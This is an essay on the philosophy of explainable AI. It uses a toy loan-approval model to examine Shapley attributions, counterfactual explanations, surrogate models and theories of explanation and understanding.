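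| Features set to our applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| income | 1/4 |
| savings | 1/4 |
| default | 3/4 |
| income and savings | 0 |
| income and default | 1/2 |
| savings and default | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 |

The three features can be set in six orders. Default comes first in two of them, and setting it to "none" raises the average output from 3/8 to 3/4, a change of +3/8. It comes second in two more, once after income and once after savings, and each time the average rises from 1/4 to 1/2, a change of +1/4. In the last two orders it comes third, when the output is already 0 and doesn't change. The average of the six changes is +5/24, which is the score for default. The same procedure gives −7/24 each for income and savings. The three scores add up to −3/8, which is her output minus the average output.

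So her clean record makes no difference in one explanation but counts in her favour in the other, even though the model, the applicant and the formula are the same and both calculations are right. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, conclude that attributions of this kind explain an output *in contrast to* some reference, and that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. The first set of scores answers the question "Why did the model refuse her when it approved that other applicant?" *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the second sort as explaining why she got this output rather than the average one, and points out that there may be no case with the average output. There is none here, because the average is three eighths of an approval and each applicant is either approved or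 refused.

### Choosing the reference

Merrick and Taly found the same effect with real loans. They trained a model on data from the lender Lending Club and looked at a high-income borrower whom it would reject, with a default-risk score of 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, those three contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and recently opened accounts contributed 0.11. Merrick and Taly call these results quite different, which slightly overstates the change, because recently opened accounts still contributed far more than any of the other three. But a borrower who wanted to know how she differed from successful applicants would be wrong to conclude from the first comparison that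 her credit score played no part.

Comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones still requires choosing which accepted applicants to use. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) distinguishes asking why the model rejected someone when it accepted *similar* people from asking what sets her apart from accepted people in general, who may be nothing like her. Even among similar people, the choice affects the scores. Two approved applicants each differ from our applicant in only one respect. Compared with the one who has a high income but no savings, she gets −1 for income and 0 for savings. Compared with the one who has savings but a low income, she gets 0 for income and −1 for savings.

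Averaging over many references can also hide a feature's importance. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had the largest score of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its average score was still close to zero, because its scores were positive against some hours and negative against others, and they cancelled out.

The choice of how to fill in missing features brings back the difference between the model and the world. Merrick and Taly imagine a model that recommends applicants for a job moving furniture, and recommends all men and no women. In their data 90% of applicants are men, and every applicant who is good at lifting is a man. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it fills in missing features with values that are likely given the features we know. The average recommendation over all applicants is 0.9. For a man who is good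 at lifting, it rises to 1 as soon as we learn either fact about him, because every good lifter is a man. Each feature therefore gets 0.05, although the model doesn't use lifting. If we fill in missing features without regard to the known ones, sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0.

An auditor looking for sex discrimination should prefer the second pair of scores. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out more generally that different ways of filling in features suit different questions. It recommends ignoring the connections between features if we want to explain the model, and modelling the effects of interventions if we want to explain the real-world process that generates the data. As with the distractor that cancelled noise, no score is correct until someone has specified which of these they want to explain.

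### Understanding why and understanding a system

Philosophers have a similar distinction between understanding *why* something happened and what seems to be a different kind of understanding, called "objectual," of an object such as a system or a body of knowledge. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) follows the epistemologist Stephen Grimm in arguing that understanding why is just objectual understanding on a small scale. He therefore rejects the tempting view that an explanation of an output aims at understanding why and an explanation of the model aims at objectual understanding.

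Páez asks us to imagine a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person *knows* why the earth is warming, but he has no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Páez thinks this person doesn't *understand* why the earth is warming, because understanding involves being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. To do that, he would need a basic grasp of how the atmosphere behaves. By the same reasoning, understanding a model's decision requires some grasp of the model.

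The argument shows that understanding why requires some objectual understanding, not that understanding why is a kind of objectual understanding. The weaker conclusion is what matters to explainable AI, and it leaves open how much objectual understanding is enough. Our applicant might only want to know what would have happened if she had a higher income or some savings. To work that out, she needs to know how the model treats people without a default, who make up half of the possible applicants.

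Páez also denies that people can get the grasp they need by trying out different inputs. He writes that this gives them only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base", whereas true counterfactual reasoning is "purely theoretical" and rests on knowledge of how the model works. That seems too strong. Anyone who tries all eight applicants on the lender's model can answer every what-if question about its decisions, even without knowing how it works inside. Páez himself says earlier in the paper that adjusting an input and watching the effects is a way to begin understanding a system.

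His worry is more serious when there are too many cases to try. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, there are over a million possible applicants. Someone who has tried fifty needs a reason to think the rest follow the same pattern, and knowing how the model works could give her one.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations seem to be an exception to Páez's view, which implies that nobody can explain a decision to a person who learns nothing about the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell 2017) gives the example of telling someone that she was denied a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have been offered one if it had been £45,000. In general, such an explanation states that the model returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another if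 those variables had been different and all the others the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible.

Wachter and colleagues want these statements to help a person understand why she got the decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a different one. They claim that none of this requires explaining the system's internal logic. It also doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world, because the statements are only about what the model would return.

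They are right about the internal logic. The lender can tell our applicant that she would have been approved with savings, and she can understand this without having heard of neural networks. So if "some grasp of the model" means a grasp of its inner workings, counterfactual explanations refute Páez's claim that answering what-if questions depends on it.

But the lender could only find this out by running the model on a case other than the applicant's, and it would have to rule out smaller changes before calling this one the smallest possible. The applicant learns how the model would treat a second case, which tells her a little about the model's behaviour. With three yes-or-no inputs there are eight possible applicants, and so 256 possible models, since a model can approve or refuse each applicant. Knowing that the lender's model refuses her but would approve her with savings narrows these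 to 64. She can now answer one what-if question, which by Páez's standard puts her in much the same position as the man who has heard about greenhouse gases.

Wachter and colleagues could reply that she has what she needs. They treat explanations as a way to help people act, and a person can act on good advice that she doesn't fully understand. This reply is fair for someone who only wants a loan, but less convincing for their first aim, understanding the decision. Their recommendation to give people several different counterfactuals serves that aim better, because she learns more about the model with each one. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing methods produce a single kind of counterfactual, tailored to one input.

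Páez also objects that counterfactual statements aren't explanations. We answer "Why did she get a refusal rather than an approval?" with facts, such as her lack of income and savings, but we answer "What would have got her an approval?" with a hypothetical. This objection matters less if Woodward is right that we explain an event by saying what would have happened if its causes had been different. The hypothetical is then part of the explanation, and the remaining complaint is that one hypothetical isn't enough.

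### From this case to the next

People rarely want to understand an output purely for its own sake. A developer who finds a mistake wants to know whether it will happen again, and an auditor reviewing one woman's case wants to know whether the model will treat the next woman the same way. This raises the question of how much they can infer about other cases from a correct explanation of one output.

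Take the scores of −1/2 for income, −1/2 for savings and 0 for default, which we got by comparing our applicant with an approved one who had both a high income and savings. The lender's rule produces these scores, but so do the two other rules in this table:

| The model approves applicants with | Low income, savings, no default | High income, savings, earlier default |
|---|---|---|
| no default, and high income *or* savings | approve | refuse |
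| high income or savings, whatever their record | approve | approve |
| no default, and high income *and* savings | refuse | refuse |

The second rule gives the same scores because it differs from the lender's rule only for people with a default, and neither applicant in the comparison has one. Under the third rule, the applicant loses her approval if we remove either her income or her savings, so whichever we remove first gets the −1. Under the lender's rule, whichever we remove second gets it. Income and savings therefore average −1/2 each under both rules. Of the 256 possible models, 32 would give these scores. From the scores, an applicant couldn't tell whether savings alone would get her the loan, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the model uses defaults.

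The counterfactual explanation answers the applicant's question, since savings alone would not have been enough under the third rule, but it doesn't help the auditor. The scores against the average of all eight applicants differ between the three rules only because calculating them requires running the model on all eight. In each case, what we can infer about other applicants depends on how much of the model's behaviour towards them went into the explanation.

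It can be hard even to tell what explanation has been given for an image classification. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, describe an attribution map that highlights a twenty-year-old's teeth as the reason for classifying her as a young adult. The network may have responded to the whiteness of her teeth or to her smile. The map is compatible with both possibilities, although they lead to different predictions about a photograph of her frowning.

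Explanations of outputs can still help us learn about a model. When Ribeiro and colleagues saw the weight on "Posting", they had good reason to suspect that the classifier would fail on posts from elsewhere, and the training data supported the suspicion. One explanation can be enough to raise a doubt about a model, because a single bad reason is already a fault, but removing a doubt takes much more. A sensible explanation of one refusal is no evidence about unexamined refusals, unless whoever supplies it also states the range of cases it holds for. Mittelstadt and colleagues think surrogates need this information and that researchers generally fail to provide it.

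If our applicant saves for a year and applies again, she is herself a new case. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that advice like the lender's is useful only if the applicant can actually make the recommended change and the model stays the same in the meantime. Suppose she builds up her savings by falling behind on another loan, which goes into default. She now has the savings the lender advised, but the model refuses her again. The lender's advice was correct for an applicant with no default, but she had no way of knowing that a default would matter.

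## Do theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks, and must the explanation be true?

A lender could avoid giving incomplete advice by telling applicants everything its model does. This takes one sentence for a model with three inputs, but for a large network it would take a file of millions of weights, and philosophers disagree about whether such a file could explain a refusal. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that it could. They think neural networks have always been explainable under theories that philosophers of science developed for other purposes, but that people lack an explanation they can understand.

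### Four theories and one network

We can turn the lender's rule into a very small network. Let *i* be 1 if the applicant has a high income, *s* be 1 if she has savings and *d* be 1 if she has an earlier default, and let each be 0 otherwise. A single neuron with weights 1, 1 and −2 approves her if and only if

*i* + *s* − 2*d* > 0.5

Either a high income or savings is enough to pass the threshold, but a default subtracts as much as the two add together. Our applicant scores 0, so the network rejects her application.

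Erasmus and colleagues would already count this as an explanation in Hempel's sense. The formula serves as the law, her three inputs are the particular facts, and the refusal follows by deduction. Their own example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, in mammograms. To explain why it put an image in a certain category, we would list the weights, the connections, the numbers that encode the image and the rule that the network picks the most probable category, and then deduce the category from them. The list would be enormous, but the deduction would be of the same kind.

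Erasmus and colleagues apply three other theories to the same network. Hempel's second theory covers events that laws make only probable, and they use it to explain why the network is accurate. In a hospital trial, the network agreed with experts on 90% of images, and the details of its training on 41,479 mammograms are supposed to make such agreement likely. Wesley Salmon held that we explain something by tracing the causal processes and interactions that lead to it, so here we would follow the signals from node to node. The new mechanists would describe the nodes and layers, what they do and how they are organised. This description could include the electronic circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues think it can stop at the nodes unless the classification turns out to depend on something lower.

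Complexity does not make a thing less explainable on any of these theories. Suppose we explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by saying that someone brought a magnet near it and that magnets attract iron and steel. We could replace this simple law with detailed laws of magnetism and motion, and add the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The explanation would be harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation, because the ball's movement would still follow from true laws and facts. Likewise, we can still explain something by describing its mechanism when the mechanism has more parts.

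Erasmus and colleagues use this point to argue that greater accuracy makes networks harder to understand but no less explainable. Understanding depends on the person as well as on the explanation, so a person can have an explanation without understanding it. They are responding to many people who believe that accurate networks are less explainable, and that we can't judge whether to trust what we can't explain. It would follow that the more accurate a system is, the less we can tell whether to trust it, which is odd, since accuracy ought to count in its favour. Someone who thinks an explanation must suit its audience will reject this reply from the start.

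Relevance is also a problem, whoever the audience is. The deduction of our applicant's refusal mentions the weight of −2, but this weight has no effect on her result, because she has no default for it to multiply. We could change it to −5 and the refusal would still follow. Philosophers illustrate the problem with salt that someone has put a spell on. The salt dissolves in water, and mentioning the spell doesn't help explain why. Erasmus and colleagues say that an explanation with irrelevant premises is worse but still an explanation, and that the complexity of an accurate network isn't irrelevant in the way the spell is. That may be true of the network as a whole, but many of the weights may have no effect on a particular output, and we can't tell which ones from a complete list.

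### What interpretation adds

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable one. In a *partial* interpretation, we keep some of the original, usually the explanandum, and look for a better explanans or a shorter derivation. In a *total* interpretation, every part changes. Suppose an explanation of the lender's model refers throughout to "input 3", and we find out that input 3 records earlier defaults. Rewriting the explanandum, the explanans and the steps between them in terms of defaults would be a total interpretation.

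An interpretation is *local* relative to the original if it explains only some of what the original explained, and *global* if it explains all of it. A network that computes the absolute value of a number is easier to describe if we consider only positive inputs, because then the output equals the input. If we consider only applicants without a default, the lender's formula simplifies to *i* + *s* > 0.5, so either a high income or savings is enough. This explanation is true, but it covers only four of the eight possible applicants.

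Finally, an interpretation can be *approximative* or *isomorphic*. The earlier surrogate that ignored defaults approximates the lender's model. An isomorphic interpretation restates the model exactly in a more familiar form. For example, instead of using the formula, we could first ask whether the applicant has defaulted before, and refuse her if she has. If she hasn't, we approve her if she has a high income or savings, and otherwise refuse her. This gives the right answer in all eight cases. Erasmus and colleagues point out that a tree of yes-or-no questions can match a network as closely as we like, but that the trees for useful networks tend to be very large. A tree that matches such a network closely enough may therefore be no easier to follow than the network.

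These distinctions are useful because the term "local explanation" usually conflates two of them. LIME, which fits a simple surrogate near one input, produces an interpretation that is both local and approximate, but a local interpretation can also be exact. The definition fits LIME less well, because we are supposed to start with an explanation and improve it, while LIME starts with only the model's outputs for the inputs it queries. And if explanations must be true, a surrogate that gets some cases wrong may not be an explanation.

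### Are the true explanations out of reach?

Erasmus and colleagues assume that someone could write down the true explanation, however long. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, denies this. He argues that their thesis is trivial if an "explanation" is just whatever produced the output, described or not, and false if it means that we can always give a true description of what produced the output. According to Páez, the true description of an opaque model exists, but people have no access to it. We cannot observe the hidden layers directly, and many different parameter settings would produce equally good predictions, so we can't verify which setting produced a given prediction.

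A small example shows what is right about this. Here are two networks, each with two hidden neurons:

| | First hidden neuron responds to | Second hidden neuron responds to | The network approves if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | a high income or savings | an earlier default | the first responds and the second doesn't |
| Network B | a high income without a default | savings without a default | either responds |

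Both networks follow the lender's rule for all eight applicants. Someone who can only submit applications, or who has only the training data, will never find out which one the lender uses. The lender can find out by opening the file. Páez quotes a textbook definition on which a model is identifiable if enough training data could rule out all but one setting of its parameters. That definition concerns what we can infer from data, and someone who can read the parameters doesn't need to infer them. "Hidden" layers are called that because they connect only to other parts of the network, and a developer can record what every neuron in them does.

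The lender can normally repeat the calculation too. Páez says that the same inputs may not lead to the same prediction, but elsewhere he grants that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". Developers who retrain a network may well get a different one, and LIME may give different scores when it draws new random variants, but neither fact makes the finished network unpredictable. Some systems add a random choice at the end, and computers sometimes round numbers differently from one run to the next, so the repetition isn't always exact. This complicates record-keeping, but a true account of the calculation is still possible.

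The applicant can't open the file, so she may have no way to check what the lender tells her. That is a good reason to give auditors access. But factivity requires only that the explanation be true, not that she be able to verify it.

Páez's other reason is that the weights interact, so we can't make sense of how the inputs relate to the parameters. Erasmus and colleagues would agree. This interaction helps explain why networks are hard to understand, but it doesn't show that a true account is missing. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to call a true but unintelligible account an explanation. Páez would rather drop the word and speak of "understandable AI".

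Páez is more persuasive about Hempel's laws. Hempel required laws to be general, so a summary of particular facts doesn't qualify. The lender's formula describes one company's network. We could make it general by saying that *any* network with these weights approves an applicant when *i* + *s* − 2*d* exceeds 0.5, but then it would be true by arithmetic, not a law of nature. He also notes that Hempel's statistical theory was meant for single events, while Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain the network's accuracy. If we know that a program recognises cats reliably, we can expect it to recognise this cat, but we still don't know how it does so.

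These objections count against two theories that, as Páez says, philosophers now regard as "museum pieces". He wonders why Erasmus and colleagues didn't use Woodward's theory instead. They answer that Woodward's theory includes the idea that some explanations are deeper or more satisfying than others, and they want to keep that separate from whether a thing can be explained. But we do want to know which of several true explanations is better, so this could equally be a reason to use Woodward's theory.

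### What makes one explanation deeper than another

Woodward requires an explanation to include a generalisation that describes what would happen if conditions changed. This generalisation needn't be a law of nature, and it may hold for only one system. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman builds on his earlier work applying Woodward's theory to machine learning. On that approach, we explain an output by stating a generalisation that fits the actual input and output and correctly describes how some other input would have led to a different output. Woodward allows the generalisation to be only approximately true.

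A bare counterfactual such as "With savings, you would have been approved" falls short of this. It helps a person understand the decision only if it suggests a generalisation to her, and she may infer the wrong one. Páez describes a study by van der Waa and colleagues that gives this view some support. People who saw only counterfactuals did no better than people who saw no explanations, either at identifying the factor behind a system's advice or at predicting its advice in new situations. People who saw rules were better at identifying the factor but no better at prediction. So a rule isn't always enough either, perhaps because it can be too narrow to help with the next case.

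Buijsman holds that an explanation is deeper if its variables are more abstract, if it covers more cases, or if it is more accurate. We can compare two explanations of the loan refusal:

1. Among applicants with no savings and no earlier default, the model approves those with a high income and refuses the rest. Our applicant has a low income.
2. Among applicants with no earlier default, the model approves those with financial resources, meaning a high income, savings or both, and refuses the rest. Our applicant has no financial resources.

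Both explanations are true, and the applicant can learn from either how she could have got a different result. The first covers two of the eight possible applicants and the second covers four. "Financial resources" is also more abstract than "a high income", because a high income is only one way of having financial resources here. The second explanation is therefore deeper. She can use it to work out what would have happened if she had had savings, which she can't do with the first.

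We could widen the scope further by dropping "with no earlier default". The generalisation would then cover all eight applicants but be wrong about three. Buijsman's criteria favour both scope and accuracy but don't specify how much of one to give up for the other. In this case we don't have to choose, because we can say that the model approves people who have resources and no earlier default, which is right about everyone. For a large network, there may be no sentence that is both this general and this accurate.

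An explanation can also be too abstract. "The model refuses applicants who don't meet its criteria" is true of every applicant, but it is useless because we can only find out who meets the criteria by seeing whom the model approves. The variables in an explanation need a meaning that doesn't depend on the output.

An explanation can even cover more than one model. Networks tend to pick up an irrelevant feature if it correlates with the right answer in the training data, as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them did. From this, the developer can work out what would probably happen if she added pictures of wolves on grass, though not exactly how the classifier handles a given photograph.

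### Can a mathematical object have causes?

Buijsman now doubts that explanations of this sort are causal. A trained network is a function from inputs to outputs, and a function is an abstract object. He argues that software is abstract too, because we don't identify a program with any one computer that runs it, and if a computer departs from the program, we say the computer has gone wrong. If the lender's model is abstract in this way, strictly speaking nothing inside it causes anything. Páez objects to using Salmon's theory on similar grounds. The signals between nodes are numbers, and he thinks it is only an analogy to say that they interact. He also wouldn't apply the theory to the electronics instead, partly because each run of a program may use different physical parts of the computer.

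Buijsman keeps most of Woodward's theory but drops the requirement that explanations be causal. A model's output still depends on its input, and the function it learned depends on its training data, so we can ask what would have happened if either had been different. Counterfactuals about pure mathematics are hard to make sense of, since 2 + 2 couldn't have been 5, and Buijsman draws on a theory that uses impossible worlds to handle them. But most questions about a model are easier. To find out what the model would have returned if our applicant had had savings, we can run the same function on a different input.

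Without causes, though, it is less clear why explanations go in only one direction. If we know that the lender's model approved someone with no savings, we can deduce that she has a high income, but the approval doesn't explain her income. A causal theory can account for this, since effects don't explain their causes, but a function by itself has no before and after. Buijsman answers that the model is linked to the computers that run it, where the input comes first.

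The link also matters because the computer, rather than the function, refuses the loan, and that refusal is an event with causes. Suppose a faulty memory chip changed the weight on savings to 0, and the computer refused someone with savings, a low income and no default. Under the function, she should have got the loan, so we would need a causal story to explain why she didn't. When the computer works properly, we can use the function to work out which changes to the input would have changed what the computer did, and a causal explanation in Woodward's style needs exactly this information. So we should say whether we are explaining the function or the event, but we can use much the same method for both.

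### The rationalisation objection

The explanations of the refusal we just compared were all exactly true, except the one that ignored defaults. Researchers studying a large network often can't find a generalisation that is both short and true, so they fit a surrogate model and draw conclusions about the network from it.

Many people suspect that explaining a network with a surrogate model is cheating, because the surrogate reaches its answers in a different way and may only supply plausible reasons for a decision that the network made on other grounds. Fleisher (2022) calls this the rationalisation objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. In Fleisher's version of the argument, surrogates don't compute the same function as the original, and they are imperfectly faithful, meaning that they sometimes give different outputs. A model with both defects probably doesn't provide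 much understanding of the original, so surrogates don't either. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, go further and say that people are left with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the system better.

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere. If it were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would be equal to that model, and we would need only the explanation. This is part of her case for using inherently interpretable models when the stakes are high.

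Rudin's argument doesn't account for explanations that are incomplete but not wrong. "Among applicants with no earlier default, the model approves those with a high income or savings" is true without exception, but the lender couldn't use it in place of the model, because it doesn't cover any other applicants. The argument does apply to surrogates meant to cover every case, and in practice to most local ones too. LIME's surrogates usually misclassify some cases even in the region they are fitted to.

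### Surrogates as idealised models

Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the models they explain and are imperfectly faithful to them. He argues that they can still provide understanding, because scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. Real molecules do take up space and attract each other, and physicists have a more accurate equation that accounts for this. Yet students who learn the simple law still come to understand something about gases.

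Another of his examples departs further from the truth. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will share blood with one that hasn't. Biologists use a model to explain how this could have evolved. In the model, pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other. Bats that help those who help them do better in the long run, so the habit spreads. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Both assumptions are far from true, and sexual reproduction does affect how traits spread, but leaving it out makes the effect of returning favours easier to see.

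Fleisher identifies three benefits of such idealisations and claims that LIME has them all. Idealisations make a model simple enough to follow. They show what makes no difference, as when the ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero. They also leave out some real influences so that we can concentrate on the ones we care about. For instance, LIME ignores the effects of very large changes to an applicant's file, which are less useful to her than the effects of small ones.

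The loan surrogate has the same three features: it is simple, it gives default a weight of zero, and it directs attention to income and savings. It can still mislead. A physicist who sees a zero in the gas law knows that molecules do attract each other, and roughly when this starts to matter. The applicant has no such knowledge of the lender's model, so she could easily take the zero to mean that the model ignores defaults. Fleisher grants that the three features are only fallible signs of a good idealisation, since a plain mistake can also make a model simpler. He says there must also be the usual scientific grounds for trusting a surrogate, such as successful predictions. He admits that successful uses may be rare at present, because different methods often give conflicting results about which inputs mattered, and some methods are easy to manipulate.

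Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare surrogates to scientific models, but they draw a more cautious conclusion. Engineers can safely use Newton's physics because they know it fails at very high speeds and very small scales. An expert who knows where a surrogate fails can likewise use it to answer what-if questions. A layperson who is handed the surrogate as "the explanation" may be worse off than without it. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between the properties a scientific model shares with its target, those it doesn't share, and those nobody has checked. In the loan surrogate, the positive weights on income and savings match the loan model, but the zero weight on default doesn't match once an applicant has either of the other two. For most surrogates of large networks, many properties haven't been checked.

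Fleisher thinks this caution is mistaken, but the two positions are compatible. He argues that a false model *can* provide understanding, and the caution is about what its users need to know before it will.

Good predictions are not enough to tell a useful idealisation from a misleading one. Suppose that everyone in the lender's records who has a high income also has savings, and everyone with a low income has none. A surrogate that approves people with a high income and no default will then match the model on every applicant in the records. But it will falsely imply that savings alone wouldn't help our applicant. A researcher would discover the error by changing savings but not income and rerunning the model, as LIME does. The gas law passes the corresponding test. If we heat a gas in a sealed container, the pressure rises roughly as the law predicts, even though the law is wrong about the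 molecules.

Woodward's theory helps to explain the difference. A useful surrogate predicts roughly correctly how the model's output would change if the inputs changed, within a range that its users know about. It can do this even if it is quite wrong about how the model produces that output. We can then explain the refusal by saying that either a high income or savings would have got the applicant the loan. This is true, although we learned it from a surrogate that is partly false. On this view, factivity still holds because it applies to what we conclude from the surrogate, not to everything in it.

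The rationalisation objection still holds if we want to know how the model works inside. Networks A and B reach the same decisions by different computations, and even a surrogate that matches those decisions perfectly can't show which computation the lender's model uses. A developer who wants to know which neuron to alter would have to look at the network itself.

Rudin's recommendation doesn't depend on the objection either. Fleisher agrees that there is little reason to use an approximation if an interpretable model would do the job equally well. Páez describes a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, developed by Letham, Rudin and others, that was about as accurate as one standard machine-learning method and not much worse than two others. Páez presents the list as a surrogate, but it is an example of what Rudin recommends, since the rules came from data and not from another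 model. According to Fleisher, however, many developers believe that deep networks are significantly more accurate at tasks such as recognising images and translating text.

The choice is easy for the lender because its whole rule fits in a sentence. A hospital whose network finds tumours that no short list of rules would has to weigh the patients it might miss without the network against the risk of relying on a surrogate. It can reduce that risk by checking the surrogate on altered images and telling doctors where it fails. A hospital that isn't prepared to do this work would have a strong reason to follow Rudin's advice.

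## Is an explanation whatever produces understanding?

A surrogate model can be partly false and still help a doctor understand how a network will behave. Perhaps it counts as an explanation because it produces that understanding, and laws, causes and mechanisms matter only because citing them often has the same effect. Some philosophers define explanation this way, as whatever produces understanding. They call the account "functional" because it defines an explanation by what it does.

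Psychologists use "functional" differently. For them, a person has *functional understanding* of an alarm clock if she knows what it is for, even if she knows nothing about its circuits. Someone could accept the functional definition of explanation and still think the best explanations of clocks, or of neural networks, describe their parts.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

Hempel thought a theory of explanation should leave understanding out. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, describe an argument that Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave in 1948. If understanding is subjective, it is a feeling of familiarity, and scientists shouldn't require explanations to produce a feeling. If it is objective, it is just knowing a correct deduction from laws, so requiring understanding adds nothing to requiring the deduction.

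In 2014, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld answered that understanding need not be either of these things. He thinks philosophers spent fifty years refining theories of explanation while neglecting understanding, and that they now know enough about understanding to define explanation in terms of it. On his view, explanations are whatever brings about understanding, under the right circumstances and in the right way.

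To make this precise, he starts with the act of explaining. One person explains something to another if she produces a representation, such as a sentence or diagram, that is meant to improve the other person's understanding and does so once properly taken in. What the other person comes to understand must also resemble what she represented. Content is an explanation if someone could use it in such an act.

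The right circumstances are normal ones, in the sense of how things ought to go rather than how they usually go. An attempt to explain can fail because the listener has conflicting beliefs, because the explanation demands too much computation, or because someone is shooting him. These failures don't stop the content from being an explanation. If our refused applicant is too upset to follow a clear letter from the lender, the letter still contains an explanation.

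It is harder to say whether a file of a million weights contains an explanation. Nobody can understand it, but we could blame either the file or the limits of human readers. Wilkenfeld accepts that his notion is permissive and that some explanations will be usable only in very narrow contexts. He thinks it will usually be clear what we should value once we have specified the context and the audience's existing beliefs. So the file might be an explanation for some very unusual reader, but it would be no use to the applicant.

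The phrase "in the right sort of way" rules out strange causes of understanding. If a conjuror cast a spell that made us understand gravity, we wouldn't say the spell explained gravity. Similarly, an applicant might receive a letter so rude that she hires an expert, who tests the model and tells her how it works. The letter led to her understanding, but she didn't gain it from the letter's content.

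Some philosophers believe that understanding a thing means having an explanation of it. If they are right, the definition is circular, so Wilkenfeld needs a notion of understanding that doesn't mention explanation. He proposes that a person understands something when she can manipulate her mental representation of it. For example, the applicant understands the refusal if she can imagine herself with savings, or with an earlier default, and work out what the model would have done.

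The definition may still be circular if we can only describe "the right sort of way" as the way explanations usually work. Wilkenfeld would prefer to avoid this, but says an illuminating definition would be worth having even if it didn't reduce explanation to something else.

### Proofs that explain

Mathematics is a good test of the account, because causal theories of explanation don't seem to apply there. One theorem doesn't cause another, yet mathematicians often say that one proof explains a result while another only establishes it.

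D'Alessandro and Lehet's *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics* discusses six-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad. Each number is formed by writing the three digits of a row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards, so the row 1, 2, 3 gives 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, since each line can be read starting from either end, and all of them are divisible by 37.

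We could prove this by dividing each of the sixteen by 37. This would leave no doubt about the result, but it would still look like a coincidence. Another proof starts from the fact that the three digits are always equally spaced, so we can write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. Adding up the six places gives

111111*a* + 12210*d* = 1221 × (91*a* + 10*d*)

and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. Now we can see why 37 divides every one of them.

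Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos use Wilkenfeld's account to say why proofs of this sort are better. They take understanding to be having a well-organised *schema*, a mental structure that helps a person remember, recognise and reason about a subject. Someone with a schema for houses expects a house to have rooms and can guess what is behind a door. They count a proof as explanatory if it helps readers build or improve a schema. Other philosophers have tried to define explanatory proofs by features such as unifying many results or using a property that stands out in the theorem. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos think these features make understanding more likely but don't define explanation.

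D'Alessandro and Lehet agree that explanations are what produce understanding, but they reject this account of understanding. A reader of the proof about 37 learns why the result holds, but she may know almost nothing else about these numbers and so lack a rich schema for them. Conversely, experts had a lot of organised knowledge about colouring maps when Appel and Haken proved in 1976, with a computer's help, that four colours are always enough. The proof used that knowledge, but it works through a huge number of cases, and mathematicians still complain that they don't know why the theorem is true. D'Alessandro and Lehet propose that we understand why something is so when we meet certain goals, such as finding out what a fact depends on or accounting for a surprise.

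The same dispute could arise over a lender's model. An auditor might know the model's error rates, its training data and its average decision for every group of applicants, and still be unable to say why it refused a particular applicant. The auditor has plenty of understanding if that means organised knowledge of the model, but none if it means knowing what the refusal depended on. The functional account allows either meaning, so a researcher who adopts it has to define understanding before testing for it.

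### What people call an explanation

Ordinary usage gives some support to Wilkenfeld's view. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe experiments by Waskan and colleagues, who told participants about a scientist modelling the cause of bursts of gamma rays. In one version, the model enabled the scientist to understand the bursts. In another, nobody understood them yet, but a competent scientist could have done so by studying the model. In a third, the model was too complex for anyone to learn from, though it had other virtues, such as predictive power. Participants agreed more strongly that the model "constitutes an explanation" when somebody had actually understood something. Scientists showed the same pattern in further experiments.

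Some of these stories also differed in what the scientist had found in the model, and participants might have been responding to that. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo therefore wanted to keep the explanation itself fixed, and they used a known quirk in how people judge others to do it. Suppose a company chairman learns that a programme will harm the environment, and he goes ahead for the profit. People tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If he learns that the programme will *help* the environment and goes ahead for the same reason, they tend not to say that he helped it intentionally. Their judgments about whether he "knew" what would result differ in a similar way. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo think this is because breaking a norm reveals more about what is in a person's mind than following one does.

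In their first experiment, with 209 participants, they found the same asymmetry in judgements about whether someone *understood*. They then found it in judgements about whether someone had received an *explanation*. The asymmetry disappeared when they stated in the story how much the people involved understood. So people seem to decide whether something was an explanation partly by deciding whether anyone understood it.

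This is evidence about how people ordinarily use the word, and a regulator might have good reasons not to follow that usage. Whether a lender has explained a decision shouldn't depend on whether the decision was harmful.

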